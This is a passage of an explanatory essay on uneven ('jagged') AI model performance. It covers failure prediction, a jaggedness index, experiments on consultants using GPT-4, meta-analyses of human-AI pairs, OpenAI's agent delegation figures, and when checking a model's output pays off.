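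The forecasts were scored by AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The program averaged 0.84 when it had trained on questions from the same tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that made its forecasts from the text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones.

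Model failures are therefore far from random, and much of the pattern can be explained by task demands that people can understand. But an AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the program ranks them the wrong way round one time in four. Predicting failure on an unfamiliar task is like predicting it on the entirely new benchmark. The drop in AUROC was largest for reasoning models, between 0.05 and 0.11, which Zhou and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of varied and very difficult questions in their collection. The newest OpenAI model in the study was o1. All the questions were text, so the results don't cover tasks with pictures, and they tell us little about agents.

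The method may also be weakest on the failures that surprise people most. None of the 18 scales measures whether a model has access to the letters in a word. A rater that misses a hidden constraint, such as the one in the car wash question, will rate the question as easy. Researchers could add a scale for each such weakness, but only after discovering it.

### Measuring jaggedness itself

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a simpler summary for users and policymakers. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model with people on each of a list of skills:

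z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. A z of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Values above 3 count as 3 and those below −3 count as −3, so a single superhuman skill can't dominate the result. The list of z values is the model's jaggedness profile, and the standard deviation of those values is its jaggedness index. A model with the same z at everything has an index of 0, even if it is far below people, so a low index doesn't mean a model is good.

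In a worked example with two skills, Gemini 2.5 Pro had z-scores of 1.99 in competition mathematics and −1.02 on the first generation of ARC puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on both, at 2.29 and 0.47, and had a lower index of 0.91. Morris and colleagues call Gemini 3 Pro the smoother model, but stress that the example only illustrates the method.

How jagged a model looks depends largely on which skills are tested. Gemini 3 Pro did far worse than people on the mazes in BabyVision, so replacing the puzzles with mazes would probably make it look very jagged. Some of the smoothing may come from training on similar puzzles, as ARC Prize suspects. A broad category such as mathematics can also hide the failures that started the discussion, since a model could do well in competitions and still rank 9.11 above 9.9.

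The proposal doesn't include a test of whether the profile or the index helps anyone predict a model's failures. Users could at least learn from a profile which kinds of task need checking, but they couldn't learn this from the index, because it leaves out which skills are weak. Morris and colleagues also suggest that future research compare the profile from benchmarks with the one that users perceive. A large difference could mean that users don't know how to get the best results from a model, or that the benchmarks don't resemble what people ask it to do.

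## Measuring what people and models achieve together

People who can't foresee a model's mistakes may still catch them when they read its answer. The harm from a mistake therefore depends on how people work with the model, which testing the model alone can't measure. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured this with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in the study that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier".

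### Consultants with and without GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports two experiments with consultants, one on work that suited GPT-4 and one on a problem that didn't. Each consultant took part in only one experiment and first did a similar task without AI, so that the researchers could measure their initial skill. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after brief training in prompting.

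For the work suited to the model, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. Their 18 tasks included listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release.

The other 373 consultants advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 gave the wrong answer if someone simply pasted in the instructions and the material.

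| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence and persuasiveness, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 were about 25% faster, and graders who didn't know which consultants had GPT-4 rated their work about 32% higher. Consultants who had done worse on the opening task gained the most. On the brand problem, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by 19 percentage points on average. Consultants didn't have to use GPT-4, and good work could raise their bonuses, so they had a reason to be careful.

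GPT-4 also made wrong recommendations more convincing. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for coherence and persuasiveness than those without it. A manager who judged the recommendation by the quality of its argument would have been less likely to notice the mistake.

The training didn't keep consultants from making the mistake. Consultants who received it were right less often than those who used GPT-4 without training, although that difference could be due to chance.

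The 19 points don't measure how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work, because the researchers used only one brand problem, which they had designed and tested so that GPT-4 would struggle. They also used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and a current model might well account for what the interviews add. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a 2026 model. The consultants' behaviour may still carry over to newer models. Many of them accepted a plausible wrong answer to a question that most of their colleagues could answer without help.

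Other studies differ on who gains from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite research in which less skilled customer support workers gained the most, and research in which the best students did worse on law exams when they used AI. Among small business owners in Kenya, however, strong performers benefited from AI advice and weak ones tended to do worse.

The experiment had no condition in which GPT-4 worked alone. It shows that consultants wrote better shoe proposals with GPT-4 than without it, but not whether the proposals were better than what GPT-4 would have written by itself.

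### Two ways to judge a pair

A person and an AI system working together can be compared with the person alone or with whichever of the two does better alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls a gain in the first comparison augmentation and a gain in the second synergy:

augmentation = pair − person alone

synergy = pair − max(person alone, AI alone)

If a person scores 70 alone, an AI system scores 85 alone and the pair scores 80, augmentation is 10 and synergy is −5. The person did better with the AI's help, but the pair still scored lower than the AI alone.

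*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured how well people did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together. The experiments provided 370 comparisons on many different scales, so the researchers converted each difference to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

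The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better to begin with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that synergy averaged +0.46 where people did better and −0.54 where the AI did better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) reports that in one of the experiments, on spotting fake reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and results got worse when people made the final decision.

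A person who reviews an AI system's answers can make the results worse. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a person reviews every answer. The person corrects four of the ten wrong answers but also changes eight of the right answers to wrong ones. The final result is 86 right answers, four fewer than the system got alone, even though the person corrected 40% of the errors and left more than 90% of the right answers unchanged. As the system gets more accurate, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

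Pairs also did better at creating content than at making decisions. MIT Sloan's account of the study lists creative tasks with generative AI among the promising cases. When a person and an AI write together, the person can keep the good parts of a draft and replace the rest, whereas in a decision the two often give competing answers and someone has to choose between them.

The average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular pair, because 97.7% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Most of the systems were older programs that sort cases into categories, not language models.

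The comparison is also slightly unfair to pairs, because researchers choose the better of two measured scores after seeing both, and luck will sometimes have raised the one they choose. This effect should be small when one side is clearly better. A bigger practical problem is that someone deciding who should do a job doesn't have the scores yet.

### Newer experiments

Newer research supports the finding. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to the 2024 study, covers 1,955 comparisons between pairs and people alone, and finds that pairs did better by 0.53 on average. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI working alone. In these, pairs did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The 2024 shortfall was smaller, at 0.23, but it falls within this interval, so the difference doesn't show that pairs are getting worse.

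Fewer than one in ten of these comparisons can therefore show whether the person contributed anything the AI couldn't have done alone. The rest have the same gap as the consultants' experiment.

Some pairs do achieve synergy. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of deciding how much stock to order. In each, a conventional planning algorithm first made a recommendation, which went to a person, to a language model, or to a language model that then advised a person. The third arrangement scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the other two. This gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment used only three ordering problems, so the gain may not carry over to others.

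In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), participants working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, and even the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B helped people do better than they did by themselves. Participants also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they must have got more out of the conversation than correct answers to copy, such as a clearer view of the problem. The study attributes the gains to people who draw out useful information, check for errors and rely on the AI only as far as it deserves.

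Both of its models date from 2024. A person has less to add when a model is right more often, so the same people might not improve on GPT-6's or Claude Fable's answers to the same questions. They might still improve on those models' answers in tasks where the models are weak, such as counting objects in a crowded picture.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Experiments usually give everyone the same short tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how AI agents perform on work that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

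| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied much more by the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users.

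In these figures, the kind of work matters more than its length. If an agent had a constant chance of a fatal error in every hour, doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success, as adding a disk roughly does in the Tower of Hanoi. A success rate of 46% would fall to about 21%, but the actual rate for the longer tasks was 35%. Researchers may have been more selective about the long tasks they handed over, which would also narrow the gap between short and long tasks.

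That selection affects the trend as well. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Some of the rise from 23% to 46% could come from better choices about what to delegate, but the rise could also understate the real improvement if researchers moved on to harder tasks. The 46% is also a share of the tasks researchers chose to delegate, not of all their work.

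An agent that can't complete a task alone may still complete it with human help. The summary in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes agents as failing 75% of complex coding tasks, but that figure includes every task they didn't complete without help, some of which may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

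Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. In Naam's reconstruction, the benchmark trend implied that the best models of early September could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with 80% success. That is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which works out to about 12 minutes. Some difference is to be expected because benchmarks favour tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as described, which lower an agent's success rate without showing that it lacks ability. Naam discusses this objection.

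Researchers use agents heavily despite the agents' low rates of unaided success. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. That is about 46 hours of activity, more than anyone can follow closely. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained of "AI slop". Yet the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have the agents for three months. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth having if someone can quickly identify its failures.

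### When a check pays

Whether someone should check an answer depends on four things: the model's accuracy p, the chance d that the check finds an error if there is one, the loss L that finding it avoids, and the cost c of the check. A check pays on average when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose an undetected error causes two hours of extra work, and a five-minute check finds 80% of errors. If the model is right 95% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 120 = 4.8 minutes, slightly less than the time it takes. If the model is right 60% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.4 × 0.8 × 120 = 38.4 minutes, almost eight times as long as it takes. Checking saves time overall when the model's accuracy is below about 94.8%.

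Suppose someone gives the model 100 tasks, 50 of each kind. Its average accuracy is 77.5%. Using that average to estimate the time saved by each check gives 21.6 minutes, which is wrong for both kinds of task.

The mistake has a large effect when time is short. If the user can check only 50 answers and picks them at random, the checks save about 1,080 minutes. If the user instead checks the 50 answers from the kind of task the model does worse on, the checks save 1,920 minutes.

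An average can also make checking seem not worthwhile for any task. If a proper check took 30 minutes instead of five, it would take longer than the 21.6 minutes it saves on average. But it would still be worthwhile for the weaker kind of task, where it saves 38.4 minutes.

OpenAI's figures differ by even more than those in the example. With the same assumptions about d and L, it would be worth spending up to 20 minutes checking an agent's work on a training run and up to 72 minutes checking its serving code. These numbers are only illustrative. Some failures are obvious without a check, such as when an agent stops and asks for help, and a missed problem in a training run could waste far more than two hours.

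L is especially large when other work builds on the answer. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematics on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Checking that sign would have prevented all three withdrawals.

The formula leaves out the right answers that a checker changes to wrong ones. Suppose the checker rejects 5% of right answers, and each of these rejections also wastes two hours. When 95% of answers are right, this wastes an average of 0.95 × 0.05 × 120 = 5.7 minutes per check, more than the 4.8 minutes saved. Such a check would do harm even if it took no time, as the human reviewers did in the example with 90 right answers. When 60% of answers are right, the same rejection rate wastes 3.6 minutes per check, and checking is still clearly worthwhile.

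### Dividing the work

The simplest way to divide the work is to give each whole task to the person or the model, whichever does it better. The meta-analysis supports this, since adding a person to an AI system that was better than the person usually made the result worse. The consultants would have done best by using GPT-4 for the shoe task and solving the brand problem without it.

However, they didn't know which kind of problem they had, and people generally predict poorly where a model will fail. A company can find out where a model fails by recording results for each kind of task, as OpenAI does, but an individual user rarely has enough results. The records also go out of date when a new model arrives. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so a rule from March about what to delegate could easily have been wrong by October.

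Work can also be divided by step within a task. On the brand problem, GPT-4 was bad at choosing the brand but good at presenting the argument. Among consultants who recommended the right brand, those with GPT-4 scored higher for coherence and persuasiveness. A consultant could have read the interviews, chosen the brand and then asked GPT-4 to help write the recommendation. The researchers didn't assign anyone to work this way, so the results only suggest that it would help.

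The inventory experiment is stronger evidence for dividing a task into steps, because it compared the full sequence of algorithm, model and person with shorter ones. OpenAI's agents also seem to divide work partly this way. eWeek reports that they mostly did coding, evaluations, troubleshooting and monitoring, while high-level planning was a small part of what they did. The Rundown AI describes an Anthropic example in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer therefore decides just before the step that is hardest to undo. This helps only if the engineer examines the repair, and someone who has approved the last 50 repairs without finding a problem may not examine the next one.

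Third, the person and the model can answer separately and then compare answers. The best evidence comes from medicine. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written case descriptions. Groups that combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different kinds of mistakes. Accuracy improved even when just one model joined a group of people or one person joined a group of models.

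This result comes from a different arrangement than many of those in the meta-analysis, which may be why the two seem to conflict. In many of the older experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then decided whether to accept it. Combining separate diagnoses by a fixed rule doesn't depend on anyone judging correctly when to trust the AI.

The value of a second opinion depends on how often both opinions are wrong. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). In another 32%, exactly one is right, and their disagreement is a reason to look more closely. If they always make the same mistakes, both are wrong in 20% of cases and they never disagree, so the second opinion doesn't help.

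*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that human and AI judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. The judgements of two copies of the same model are likely to be even more correlated, since the copies have the same weights. Correlation is less of a problem for model failures on tasks people find easy. A person and a model are unlikely to miscount the same objects in a picture for the same reason, so a quick human check catches many of these errors.

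### Checking less as models improve

A person's second opinion isn't independent if they see the model's answer first and reason from it. The consultants with GPT-4 spent 18% to 30% less time on the brand problem than those without it, and the group that spent the least time was right least often. Time isn't a direct measure of checking, because GPT-4 also saved them some writing. But the details needed to correct GPT-4's answer were in the interviews, and consultants who relied on its summary had less reason to read the interviews themselves.

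Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this "falling asleep at the wheel", after an earlier experiment that Dell'Acqua ran with professional recruiters. Recruiters advised by a better AI system put in less effort and judged job applications less accurately than those advised by a worse one. That study dates from 2022, so it isn't about today's chatbots. There is little direct evidence yet on whether people check language models less with each new release.

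Checking a model's work less is sometimes reasonable, because checks find fewer errors as its accuracy rises. In the earlier example, checking stops being worthwhile at about 95% accuracy. But when a model improves on average, people may also check less on the kinds of task where it hasn't improved. For example, if an agent monitors training runs well, people could come to trust its serving code too much.

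Less attention also makes each check less effective. If a tired or trusting reader finds only 20% of errors instead of 80%, checking the work of the model that is 60% accurate saves 9.6 minutes instead of 38.4. The check still saves more time than it takes, but four out of five errors get through, and the reader may believe that the work has been checked.

Working out an answer before looking at the model's avoids this, but it takes as long as doing the job alone. Consultants without AI took about 38 minutes on the brand problem, and 84.5% of them got it right. Suppose a model gets such problems right 60% of the time, and a consultant whose answer differs from the model's can tell which is correct. The extra work is then worthwhile if a wrong recommendation does more harm than losing about 112 minutes of work (38 ÷ (0.4 × 0.845)). Bad advice to a chief executive about where to invest easily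 does that much harm, but a bad name for a new shoe probably doesn't.
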